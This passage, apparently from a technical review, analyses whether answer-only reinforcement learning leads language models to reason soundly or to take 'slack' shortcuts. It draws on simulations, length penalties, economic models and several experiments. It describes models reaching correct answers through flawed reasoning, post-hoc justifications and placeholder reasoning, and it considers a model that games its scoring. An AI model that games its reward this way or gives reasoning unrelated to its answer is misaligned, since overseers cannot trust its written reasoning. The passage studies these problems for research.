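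Papers disagree about what pushes a model towards one of two equally rewarded kinds of response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the push to maximising average reward, and treats a KL penalty as only opposing it. Li and colleagues attribute it to finite sampling. The drift formula suggests that both are partly right. If one kind is already more common, the average update widens the gap even with infinitely many samples, but if the two are equally common, only chance differences in sampling can separate them. Shifting between the two kinds doesn't change the average reward, so the preference comes from how the updates increase it.

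#### From simulations to language models

In these simulations, each output is a separate item in a list with its own logit, which would favor bare answers. Suppose slack and sound correct responses each have a total probability of 4%, but the slack ones are all the string "1", while the sound ones are 20 differently worded proofs with a probability of 0.2% each. By the drift formula, the bare answer's logit would rise twenty times as fast as any one proof's.

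But a language model doesn't have a separate logit for each response, so an update on one proof also changes the probability of similar proofs. Huang and colleagues compared the gradients of pairs of correct solutions that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for competition problems. A solution's gradient is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make that solution more likely. Solutions that used the same method tended to reinforce each other, while solutions that used different methods had little effect on each other or worked against each other. The probabilities of solutions that share a method can therefore rise or fall together. It is less clear whether sound and unsound reasoning gain or lose probability separately, since a valid proof by induction and a botched one might well count as the same method.

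Because a model uses the same parameters for every question, training on one question can also change its responses to others. In the simulation with equal starting probabilities, the winner was a matter of luck, so over thousands of unrelated questions slack and sound responses would each win about half the time. But in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found that when real models learned to solve some mathematics problems, they became less likely to solve others correctly, and that they tended to carry over the strategies that worked on problems they already solved easily. A shortcut or a habit of careful derivation that wins on easy questions could therefore spread to harder ones.

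The usual evidence that real models lose correct strategies comes from Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy on a single attempt rose during training, while Pass@256 fell below that of the untrained model after about 300 steps. Losing alternative strategies would produce this pattern, because further attempts would repeat the same approach. Simply becoming worse at certain problems would also produce it, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that this happens too.

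Lochab and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse directly. Their method keeps the total advantage of a group's correct responses the same but gives more of it to the less probable ones. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters without a KL penalty. Average Pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points higher than with GRPO, while single-attempt accuracy was 2 points lower on the smallest model and nearly the same on the other two. Li and colleagues instead stored up to three varied correct solutions per problem from the original model, and trained on a stored solution only when it had become less likely than it was originally. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy reached 41.2%, compared with 37.9% for GRPO. After training, only 0–4% of the original model's correct solutions had become at least ten times less likely.

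Both methods help confirm that ordinary training discards correct responses it could have kept. Neither fixes slack reasoning, because both still use only the final answer to decide which responses are correct, and so protect a rare shortcut as much as a rare proof. None of these experiments separated correct responses with sound reasoning from those with unsound reasoning, so they are evidence that one kind of correct response can disappear, but not that the sound kind does.

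An entropy bonus doesn't favor sound responses over slack ones that earn the same reward either. It has the same optimum as a KL penalty whose reference model gives every possible response equal probability. All correct responses are therefore equally likely at that optimum, as Lochab and colleagues claim for a small enough bonus. The formula always leaves wrong responses some probability, though very little when the bonus is small, so their further claim that such a bonus leaves none is not quite right. In their simulation, larger bonuses moved more probability onto wrong outputs. Giving every correct response equal probability would not divide the total equally between sound and slack responses, because there is only one bare "1" but there are countless ways to write out a derivation, valid or not.

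### A price on length

Neither habit nor chance favours slack responses as such. A price on length can. Suppose that developers deduct c from the reward for each token. Sound reasoning then earns a minus c times its length on average, and unsound reasoning earns b minus c times its own. If sound reasoning is longer, the unsound route earns more when

c > (a − b) / (difference in length)

If a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, and sound reasoning takes 1,000 tokens while the shortcut takes 50, the shortcut saves 950 tokens and earns more once the per-token penalty c exceeds about 0.00053. This threshold falls as b approaches a and reaches zero when the two are equal, so any positive penalty then favours the shortcut.

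A very small penalty per token can outweigh the starting model's tendencies. If c is 0.0001, the sound response's extra 950 tokens lower its reward by 0.095. With β at 0.04, the KL formula multiplies the ratio of slack to sound responses by exp(0.095/0.04), or about 11. A model that started with three sound correct responses for every slack one would end up with about 3.6 slack ones for every sound one.

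In GRPO, the size of the length penalty, c, can matter even less, because the algorithm magnifies small differences within an all-correct group, as it did with the bonus of 0.001. If two correct responses have 50 tokens and two have 1,000, the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, almost regardless of c. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, the length penalty may be the only part of the reward that still differs between its responses.

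Xu recommends length penalties to make reasoning more efficient, and notes that among responses that earn the same for accuracy, the penalty leaves only the most concise as optimal. For the question about 7^100, the most concise correct response is "1" with no proof. A penalty meant to remove padding would therefore also remove the proof, unless the proof raised the chance of being right. The length-controlled training that Xu cites avoids part of this problem because it subtracts 0.0003 from the reward for each token by which a response is longer or shorter than the user requested.

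Limits on length have a similar effect, but only when sound responses come close to them. Lochab and colleagues, for example, capped responses at 3,072 tokens when they trained their smallest model. A response that reaches the cap before giving an answer normally earns nothing. If a tenth of the sound responses that would have succeeded run past the limit, their success rate falls from 80% to 72%. A shortcut that succeeds 80% of the time then has an advantage, even though the reward includes no penalty for length.

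The length weighting in *DeepSeekMath* is another hidden influence. Each token in a correct 50-token response gets twenty times the weight of a token in a correct 1,000-token response with the same advantage. This favours short correct responses, but it also weakens the penalty on each token of a long incorrect one, so whether it favours sound or slack reasoning overall depends on how each kind fails.

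Discounting also penalizes length, which is why it breaks the tie in Xu's model. At a discount factor of 0.999, a reward of 1 for the final answer is worth 0.951 after 50 tokens but only 0.368 after 1,000. If the shortcut takes 50 tokens and sound reasoning takes 1,000, sound reasoning earns more only when its success rate is more than about 2.6 times the shortcut's. With success rates of a = 0.8 for sound reasoning and b = 0.3 for the shortcut, sound reasoning earns slightly more, 0.294 against 0.285. A shortcut that worked 40% of the time would earn more than sound reasoning that never failed.

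None of these pressures directly selects for sound reasoning. The proof about 7^100 and the false rule about odd numbers are almost the same length, so a length penalty hardly distinguishes them. A length penalty would also remove the invented justifications that Xu wants to explain and leave only the guesses, because a justification written after a guess uses tokens and earns nothing. If models keep writing such justifications, a more likely reason is that they wrote explanations before training, or that a format reward requires some text there.

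### Economic models in which effort has a cost

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employee who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If putting more effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into the others, a larger bonus for a measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer can sometimes do better with a fixed wage than with a bonus for measured tasks.

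The economic argument explains the clever slacker well only if effort lowers a language model's reward, and generating another token doesn't do that unless the developers arrange it. The KL penalty does lower the reward, but it depends on how far the model departs from its earlier behavior, not on how much effort it makes. It therefore penalizes sound reasoning more in a model that rarely used it than in one that usually did. A length penalty is closer to a penalty on effort, and the economic argument applies there because a shorter derivation leaves more of the reward.

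The other premise is that the tasks compete. If writing out valid steps makes a correct answer more likely, then rewarding the answer also encourages the steps. In an exact tie, the steps neither help nor hinder. Economic models of this kind usually assume that an employee who is indifferent between two actions chooses the one the employer prefers. Xu's remarks about the path of least resistance assume the opposite, and nothing in the reward justifies either assumption.

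Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied a similar argument to artificial intelligence in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about many attributes of the world, but an AI system's objective covers only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so lowering one leaves room to raise another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise one that its objective covers.

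For this to apply to reasoning, giving up a sound derivation must free something that raises the reward. Suppose a model has to answer ten questions within 4,000 tokens, and each takes either a 1,000-token proof or a 50-token shortcut that always works. Ten proofs won't fit, but three proofs and seven shortcuts take only 3,350 tokens and earn the full reward. Replacing the three proofs with shortcuts would free another 2,850 tokens, but this wouldn't raise the reward because all ten answers are already correct. The limit therefore rules out most of the proofs but gives the model no reason to drop the last three.

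The theorem assumes that more of a rewarded attribute is always better, so it excludes this case, where accuracy cannot rise above 100%. If the reward penalized every token, using fewer tokens would always raise it, and the model would drop the proofs. When nothing is scarce and length is not penalized, the theorem gives no reason to expect sound reasoning to disappear.

### Reinforcement without a motive

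Xu calls the slack policy "perfectly rational", which suggests a model that knows how its work will be scored and chooses accordingly. A common objection is that reinforcement learning need not produce such a model. The reward is a number that the training software uses to determine which responses to make more likely, and the model doesn't have to know about it or pursue it. In the drift formula, for instance, one kind of response takes over because it appeared more often, without the model weighing pros and cons.

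The objection doesn't affect Xu's mathematics, since Proposition 3.1 compares the average rewards of policies and does not involve motives. But it does limit "rational" there to meaning that no other policy earns more of the training reward.

The distinction affects which shortcuts to expect. A model that pursued reward could work out an exploit it had never tried, but reinforcement has to start from something the model already produces, or something similar. In DeepSeek's run of about 5.3 million graded responses, a shortcut that occurred once in a million responses would have appeared about five times, and training could have reinforced it. A one-in-a-billion shortcut would have had about a 0.5% chance of appearing at all.

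Whether a model skips steps to pursue reward or out of reinforced habit also affects how it responds when the scoring changes. A model that pursued reward would have a reason to start reasoning soundly as soon as it was told that someone would grade its derivations. A model with the habit might carry on as before. Both could have had identical scores during training, so a high rate of slack responses is not in itself evidence of a motive.

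Training could still produce a motive of this sort. Language models learn from human text, which is full of tests, grades and people who game them, so a chain of thought might include the remark that only the final answer counts. If responses with such remarks earned more reward than others, training would make the remarks more common, along with whatever reasoning produced them. If the rewards were exactly equal, the remarks would have to spread as any other slack response does, through habit, chance or shorter length.

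## When answer-only reward favours sound reasoning, and when it does not

Sound and unsound reasoning reach the right answer equally often only in a special case. On many problems a valid derivation succeeds more often than a flawed one, so a is greater than b. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difference is enough for an answer-only reward to improve the reasoning as well. Its theorem is the main counterargument to Xu's account.

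### How a higher success rate becomes an advantage

Suppose a share p of the responses to a question reason soundly. The average reward is then m = pa + (1 − p)b. A sound response earns a on average, which is above m by (1 − p)(a − b), and an unsound response earns b, which is below m by p(a − b). GRPO divides these differences by s, the standard deviation of the rewards, so in a large group

average advantage of sound reasoning = (1 − p)(a − b) / s

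average advantage of unsound reasoning = −p(a − b) / s

Wen and colleagues derive a long formula for s, but it simplifies to √(m(1 − m)) because the reward is always 0 or 1. If a is greater than b, the first advantage is positive and the second is negative, so they conclude that training makes sound reasoning more common.

The table assumes that 20% of responses use sound reasoning (p = 0.2) and that such reasoning succeeds 80% of the time (a = 0.8).

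| Success rate of unsound reasoning (b) | Average reward (m) | s | Advantage of sound reasoning | Advantage of unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.490 | +0.816 | −0.204 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.271 | −0.442 | +0.111 |

In the first row, the reward strongly favours sound reasoning, even though the program that assigns it never checks the steps. In the last row, the same formulas favour the shortcut, and slack responses become more common. In the middle row, the two are tied, so the outcome depends on the model's habits, chance and response length.

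Sound reasoning has the largest advantage when it is rare. If it always succeeded and unsound reasoning always failed, its advantage would be +2 when 20% of responses used sound reasoning (p = 0.2), but only +0.5 when 80% did (p = 0.8). Even with a large advantage, sound reasoning may spread slowly while it is rare, because few of the sampled responses contain it.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be stable, and that it contains both right and wrong answers. It also assumes that a is greater than b, which Wen and colleagues call logical coherence. Given logical coherence, the conclusion follows in a few lines of algebra, so most of the dispute is about when that assumption is true.

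Wen and colleagues defend it by arguing that pretraining on enormous amounts of text gives a model strong expectations about which conclusions follow from which steps. But they acknowledge that a model may also have picked up wrong biases that happen to produce the right answer, and that training could then reinforce these by accident. For such cases, they suggest learning from human feedback or from another model's solutions. They use the same possibility to explain why DeepSeek found that pure reinforcement learning worked poorly on a 32-billion-parameter model, while training that model to imitate a stronger one worked well. They attribute this to unfavourable starting values of p, a and b.

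The algebra works for any division of the responses into two kinds, not only sound and unsound. The kind that succeeds more often has the positive advantage. Wen and colleagues make one such substitution themselves, with "long" and "short". The theorem therefore shows that answer-only reward favours whatever accompanies success. It doesn't show that the reward has a special connection to logic, as Wen and colleagues suggest when they contrast language models with game-playing systems.

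The values of a and b also change during training. Wen and colleagues expect b to fall as training removes spurious correlations, but it could rise on any single question. With the values in the table's first row, 16% of responses are sound and correct, 24% are unsound and correct, and 60% are wrong. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio between the two kinds of correct response, as the optimum with a weak KL penalty does, the sound share p doubles to 16/(16 + 24), or 40%, as the theorem predicts. But by then all the remaining unsound responses give the right answer, so a and b are both 1 and the reward no longer favours sound reasoning. Drift during sampling could even push the sound share back down, because unsound correct responses were more common from the start.

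In this calculation, 40% of the correct responses use sound reasoning both before and after training. Discarding wrong answers on one question can't raise that share. If it rises in experiments, there must be another cause, such as a sound method learned on one question carrying over to others.

### Testing the reasoning as well as the answer

An untrained model can catch up with a trained one on Pass@K, but Wen and colleagues object that this metric gives credit for lucky answers. They introduce CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. Suppose a model writes ten responses, of which four have the right answer but only one of those four reaches it through sound reasoning. Three responses drawn at random include a right answer 83% of the time, but the soundly reasoned one only 30% of the time.

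Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training with DAPO, an openly published recipe similar to GRPO. There were too many long solutions to check by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek judged each chain of thought three times. They reported results under three rules, which required at least one favourable verdict, at least two, or all three. They also checked some of the hardest cases themselves.

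The base model sometimes reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. In a 2024 AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, it wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and still got the correct answer, 480. In another, about a tetrahedron, it put wrong values into an equation for the volume, never worked out the result and then stated the correct answer, 104. It may have seen that answer during pretraining.

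On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K and sometimes overtook it, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The CoT-Pass@K gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data cutoff, so the base model could not have memorised its answers.

The results on other benchmarks were weaker. On Math-500 and AMC23, the base model already solved most problems soundly within a few attempts, so the trained model differed little from it. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to training only on mathematics problems with integer answers. They also argue that the mixed results don't count against the theorem, since it applies only to the questions used in training.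 For the same reason, the gains on AIME aren't direct evidence for the theorem, though they show that better reasoning can carry over to new questions.

The judge is another weak point. If its errors are independent, requiring three favourable verdicts cuts a 20% false-approval rate to 0.8%. But if the judge can't recognise a particular flaw, it will approve the solution every time. A judge that mostly notices local errors would also overrate the kind of improvement reported in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, which used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics and checked the reasoning with a measure based on formal logic. Training reduced errors in the individual steps without necessarily producing valid or correct solutions.

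A small check by hand also points the other way. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which Wen and colleagues were responding to, examined solutions to hard questions that models had answered correctly at least once. In one set, the base model had at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of the 25 questions it answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. In a second set, the base model had one for five of six questions, after excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. If lucky answers explained most of the base model's success over many attempts, its figures should have been much lower. The samples are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that the size of the gap Wen and colleagues found depends on the models, the questions and the judge.

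### Why flawed reasoning survives on easy questions

Wen and colleagues also ran the DAPO recipe for more than two weeks on 32 processors. Their model reached about 44% accuracy on single attempts, whereas DAPO's developers had reported more than 50%. Wen and colleagues divided the 17,000 training questions into easy ones, which the base model answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts, and hard ones, which it never did.

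The reasoning improved early in training, with CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 rising noticeably within the first 20 steps (16 model updates each). The share of correct answers with sound reasoning also rose steadily on both easy and hard training questions. Removing wrong answers can't explain the rise in this share, so it is better evidence for Wen and colleagues' general view than the theorem alone. Answer-only training appears to have made the reasoning behind correct answers sounder, though this conclusion depends on the judge's accuracy.

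Yet accuracy improved faster than the reasoning. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its correct responses still contained flawed reasoning. On hard questions too, the average share of correct answers rose faster than the share of those answers with sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues describe improving the reasoning as slow and difficult, and suspect that the remaining flaws are one reason Qwen2.5-32B is hard to train well without starting from examples of good reasoning.

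The formulas predict this slowdown. Suppose that on an easy question, sound reasoning now succeeds 99% of the time and unsound reasoning 97%, and that 40% of responses are sound. The advantage of sound reasoning is then +0.082, a tenth of its value in the table's first row. This figure is an average for a large group, and about 70% of groups of 16 would contain only correct answers and so produce no advantage.

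Further training on the same questions would therefore do little. *Shorter but not Worse* (Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues, 2025) points out that many developers stop using such questions. Dropping them saves computing power but leaves the flawed reasoning in place, unless training on harder questions happens to correct it. Harder questions are more likely to correct it because unsound reasoning fails more often on them, which widens the gap between a and b again.

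### A task that requires reasoning

The argument for answer-only reward is strongest when a model can't reach the answer reliably without intermediate steps. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues study such a task mathematically in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026). The model receives a jumbled list of arrows that form two separate chains of n points each. It is also given a starting point on one chain and has to name the last point on that chain. It may write down other points first, and it earns a reward of 1 if the first endpoint it names is the right one. Guessing between the two endpoints is right half the time.

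A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that no fixed number of layers is enough to solve every version of this task in one step. The proof assumes that two classes of computation, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, as most complexity theorists believe. Roughly, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, while a perfect solver for the chains could also solve the hardest problems in NC¹. Allowing any fixed number of intermediate steps doesn't help. But if the model can write as many steps as the chain needs, a single layer is enough, because the model can follow one arrow at a time.

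Ran-Milo and colleagues construct another model that earns almost the full reward without using this direct method. It mostly moves backwards along the chain, occasionally moves forwards, and almost never crosses to the other chain. It can be made to wander for any length of time before reaching the correct end. The two solutions are practically tied in Xu's sense, so the reward alone can't explain why training would produce the direct one.

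Ran-Milo and colleagues nevertheless prove that policy gradient, the family of training methods that includes GRPO, trains the model to follow the arrows if the training questions include enough easy ones, which start close to the end of the chain. Training time then grows with the square of the chain's length, and the model learns to take each step forwards with a probability as close to 1 as desired, even on longer problems than it saw in training. If every training question starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

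A simplified version shows why the easy questions matter. Suppose that at each step an untrained model follows the arrow with probability 90% and otherwise jumps to a random place, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If it starts five steps from the end, it avoids all jumps 59% of the time and gives the right answer about 80% of the time. If it starts 100 steps away, it almost always jumps at least once and is right about 50.001% of the time. Following arrows slightly more reliably noticeably raises the first success rate but barely changes the second. On the long problems, careful and careless steps lead to almost the same average reward, so a and b are nearly equal for this model, even though perfect reasoning would always succeed.

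The same risk explains why training favours the direct route over the wandering one, even without a penalty on length. While the model still makes mistakes, every extra step is another chance to jump to the wrong chain, so the direct route succeeds more often during training.

The proof covers a single-layer network, which is much simpler than a real language model. The network lacks some of the usual components, and an idealised continuous training process changes only part of it. The model must also begin with a slight preference for moving forwards. Ran-Milo and colleagues removed most of these simplifications in further experiments and saw the same behaviour. The initial preference still affects how to interpret the result, because it means that training strengthened a useful tendency the model already had.

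They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model with 3 billion parameters, on systems of arithmetic equations in which the value of one variable depends on others. The reward depended on the final answer and its format. When all the training problems were at level 15, the highest difficulty, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. When the training problems were spread evenly over levels 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%. Training on levels 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, although the test problems were harder than any in training. Including simpler problems therefore made a large difference, but Ran-Milo and colleagues go too far in saying that generalisation fails entirely without simple examples, since the model still solved about half the problems. Training on only very simple problems didn't work.

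On a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies, researchers used a language model to examine 100 correct solutions. In 98 of them, the trained model had traced the chain back from the requested variable and then computed the values in order. It wrote out this valid method even though training rewarded only the final answer.

This result doesn't carry over to every task. The equations offer few shortcuts, so a is much greater than b once the model can handle short chains. The question about the remainder of 7^100 has only five possible answers, and a false rule can produce the right one. The easy questions in Ran-Milo and colleagues' task are short problems that still reward the right method, whereas flawed reasoning also succeeds on many of Wen and colleagues' easy questions.

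### Why responses often grow longer

DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, although the reward didn't depend on length. If a clever slacker tried to use as few tokens as possible, answer-only training should have made responses shorter. Wen and colleagues explain the increase by applying their theorem to long and short responses. Longer reasoning lets a model solve a problem in smaller steps, so long responses succeed more often and training makes them more common.

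Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, analyse this in detail using a simple task. The model receives a string of numbers, each either 1 or −1, and must give their product. Its initial training data mixes short responses, which give only the answer, with long ones, which write out the running product after each number. The long method is easy to learn because each step multiplies only two numbers, whereas learning to produce the product of 50 numbers in one step is extremely hard. After this training, the model gives long responses about as often as they appeared in the data. It gets these right, but its short responses are guesses that are correct half the time.

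Suppose training then repeatedly keeps the correct responses and teaches the model to imitate them. It keeps all the long responses but only half of the short ones, so the odds of a long response double each round. If 10% of responses are long at first, the share rises to 18%, 31% and then 47% over three rounds.

The change looks sudden if the model always writes its most probable next token. A long response begins by repeating the first number, and a short guess matches that number half the time. If the share of long responses is q, after this first token the model continues with probability proportional to q and stops with probability proportional to (1 − q)/2. Once q passes one third, continuing becomes more likely than stopping, and accuracy jumps from chance to nearly 100%.

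Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model. The reward in their proof checks any written steps but gives full credit to a correct answer with no steps. Their experiments on small transformers also used a reward based only on the final answer. When a quarter of the initial examples were in the long form, GRPO quickly raised accuracy on strings of 50 numbers from chance to 100%, as responses grew from 1 token to 50. Results were similar when small models learned to multiply five-digit numbers. In the hardest version, the numbers had seven digits and only 10% of the examples were long. The model never learned the long method in its initial training, so reinforcement learning had no working long method to reinforce.

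The same pattern appeared in an existing language model, Llama 3.2 3B. The model was first trained on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included written reasoning, and then trained with GRPO. It soon matched the accuracy of a model that had learned from written reasoning on every problem, and its responses became longer. The reward here covered the format as well as the answer.

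These results make it hard to equate Xu's "path of least resistance" with the shortest response. In the multiplication of 1s and −1s, the long response takes fifty times as many tokens but is far easier to learn. If "least resistance" means the route that a model can most easily learn to use successfully, that route can be the sound one. Xu's phrase would then describe what training tends to find, without implying that the model avoids work.

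Responses don't always grow, however. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about sound. Under ordinary GRPO, its responses shrank almost to nothing, and it learned to answer without intermediate reasoning. This behaviour is much closer to what "clever slacker" suggests. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that responses from two language models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, also became shorter. It suggests that shorter responses may have helped the models finish within the token limit. If so, their reasoning need not have become worse.

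The choice of training questions can determine whether the same model's responses grow or shrink. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which handles images as well as text, on a collection of visual problems, and the model's responses became much shorter. They grew longer when the training data also included mathematics problems from the DAPO collection. The paper distinguishes length changes caused by the reward, because responses of one length succeed more often, from those caused by how an algorithm weights long and short responses. The weighting in *DeepSeekMath* causes changes of the second kind. Growing length alone therefore doesn't prove that longer reasoning helps.

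Bounhar and colleagues argue that discarding easy questions also inflates length, because the remaining questions need long solutions and the model learns to write long responses to every question. They kept moderately easy problems in the training data of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model and limited responses to about 16,000 tokens. At first, more than 15% of its responses reached the limit. During training, responses became shorter and accuracy on AIME 2025 under that limit rose from about 33% to about 70%. The final model matched the original's accuracy with solutions nearly half as long, although the reward contained no penalty for length.

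They also offer a mathematical reason for models to become verbose. On average, knowing more of a response can't increase one's uncertainty about the final answer, so a model can become surer of its answer by writing more, even if the extra text is empty. But a model that settles firmly on a wrong answer has also reduced its uncertainty, and it gets no reward. The argument therefore explains why longer responses might be more confident. Explaining why the reward would favour them also requires the fact that long responses succeed more often.

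### Traits that spread because they accompany success

Training can change the language in which a model reasons without rewarding that language directly, just as it can change length. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small model from Google, two ways of responding to multiple-choice science questions labelled A or B. The questions were of the same kind under both labels. They trained the model to answer A questions correctly and refuse B questions when it reasoned in English, and to do the reverse when it reasoned in Chinese.

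After this preparation, the model reasoned in Chinese about 40% of the time under either label. Barzdukas and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on B questions alone, rewarding only the final answer. The table gives averages over three runs.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese reasoning on B questions | 42% | 97% |
| Correct answers on B questions | 38% | 87% |
| Chinese reasoning on A questions | 40% | 95% |
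| Correct answers on A questions | 55% | 11% |

The reward made no distinction between Chinese and English. Chinese spread because the responses that answered B questions correctly were the ones that used it. It also spread to A questions, where it led the model to refuse. The model could still answer such questions in English, so the fall in accuracy on them doesn't mean it had forgotten the science.

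Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the link between language and success into the model, so the experiment doesn't show how often such links arise naturally. It does show that the mechanism behind Wen and colleagues' theorem works for a trait unrelated to good reasoning. Sound reasoning spreads under answer-only reward for the same reason Chinese did in this experiment, and its spread depends just as much on the training questions.

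In the same paper, Barzdukas and colleagues make this dependence more precise with a mathematical result. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies and let training change only how often it uses each one. Under plain policy gradient, every policy with less than the highest average reward on the training questions eventually disappears. Among policies that share the highest reward, those that started out more common keep growing relative to the rest. This agrees with the drift formula of Lochab and colleagues, but it has not been proved that the less common policies vanish completely.

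Suppose a model can either reason soundly on every question or take a shortcut on every question. Sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time. The shortcut succeeds on 99% of easy questions but only 20% of hard ones. If 80% of the training questions are easy, the shortcut succeeds 83% of the time, so reward favours sound reasoning. If 95% are easy, the shortcut succeeds about 95% of the time, so reward favours the shortcut. A model that could tell easy questions from hard ones might learn to use each method where it works best, but it would still reason unsoundly on the easy ones.

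## Correct answers that do not depend on the written reasoning

On an easy question, a model may reach its answer while processing the prompt, then write several lines of reasoning that don't affect the answer. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning. It is harder to spot than a bare answer such as "1" because a justification written afterward can look exactly like a derivation.

### Two measures of written reasoning

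In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure two properties of a model's written reasoning. Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on the reasoning. Sufficiency is whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone.

To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k of the answer it originally gave. With all T tokens in place, that probability is p_T. The score is the average over every cutting point:

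causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer and anything else, so

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With base-2 logarithms, JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. Yu and colleagues do not state which base they used, and natural logarithms would make every score about 30% lower.

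Suppose two models write the same proof that 7^100 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, and we cut the proof off at four points instead of after every token. The first model can only guess among the five possible remainders until the proof is well under way, while the second can give the correct answer from the start.

| | p after ¼ | p after ½ | p after ¾ | p at the end | Causal importance |
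|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works it out | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Already knows | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.02 |

A score near zero means that the written reasoning contributes little or nothing to the answer. Yu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model's answer was fixed before the reasoning began. That is one possibility, but a model that gives its answer a probability of 0.3 both with and without the reasoning also scores zero, even though its answer isn't fixed.

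Yu and colleagues measure sufficiency by deleting the answer from the reasoning and asking a second model, GPT-4o mini, to follow the steps and return a result, once with the original question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two results match and 0 if they differ. A plan such as "find the pattern in the remainders and apply it" might lead to an answer only when the model can also see the question, in which case it would score 0. The test is lenient, as they acknowledge, because reasoning can omit steps and still pass. It also doesn't check that the steps are valid.

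### Forty tasks before and after training

Yu and colleagues applied both measures to 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems that a program can score. Their main model was Qwen2.5-3B, and they chose tasks that it could solve only some of the time. For each task, they trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 examples, rewarding the final answer and allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

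Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. Training didn't degrade the reasoning on every task, but it often left reasoning that had little effect on the answer. On 4×4 sudoku puzzles, for example, the trained model wrote one sentence that would fit any such puzzle, saying it would deduce the missing numbers from the rules. Llama 3.2 3B, trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", placeholder text from the prompt.

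Tasks with higher causal importance before training tended to have higher causal importance afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.40. The same was true of sufficiency, with a correlation of 0.62. One would expect this if training mostly amplifies ways of responding that the model already has.

To test whether the reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained the model again on each task to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were on average 5 percentage points less accurate than those trained to answer directly. They were 18 points more accurate on tasks where at least one score ended high. The low-scoring tasks are close to the tie in Xu's theory, because writing out the steps brought no more reward than leaving them out.

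Such comparisons can mislead if the model finds a way to reason anyway. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examined models that can respond with or without a reasoning phase. When researchers trained them only to respond without it, much of the improvement came from reasoning that the models did anyway. Yu and colleagues opened the answer field right after the question and allowed no tokens for reasoning, which makes such reasoning less likely in their experiment.

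Causal importance rose on some tasks, including computing powers and countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The evidence for a geometry task is unclear because the main text reports that causal importance and sufficiency both rose, while an appendix reports that both fell for a model of the same name. Within ReasoningGym, both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on most tasks with smaller gains.

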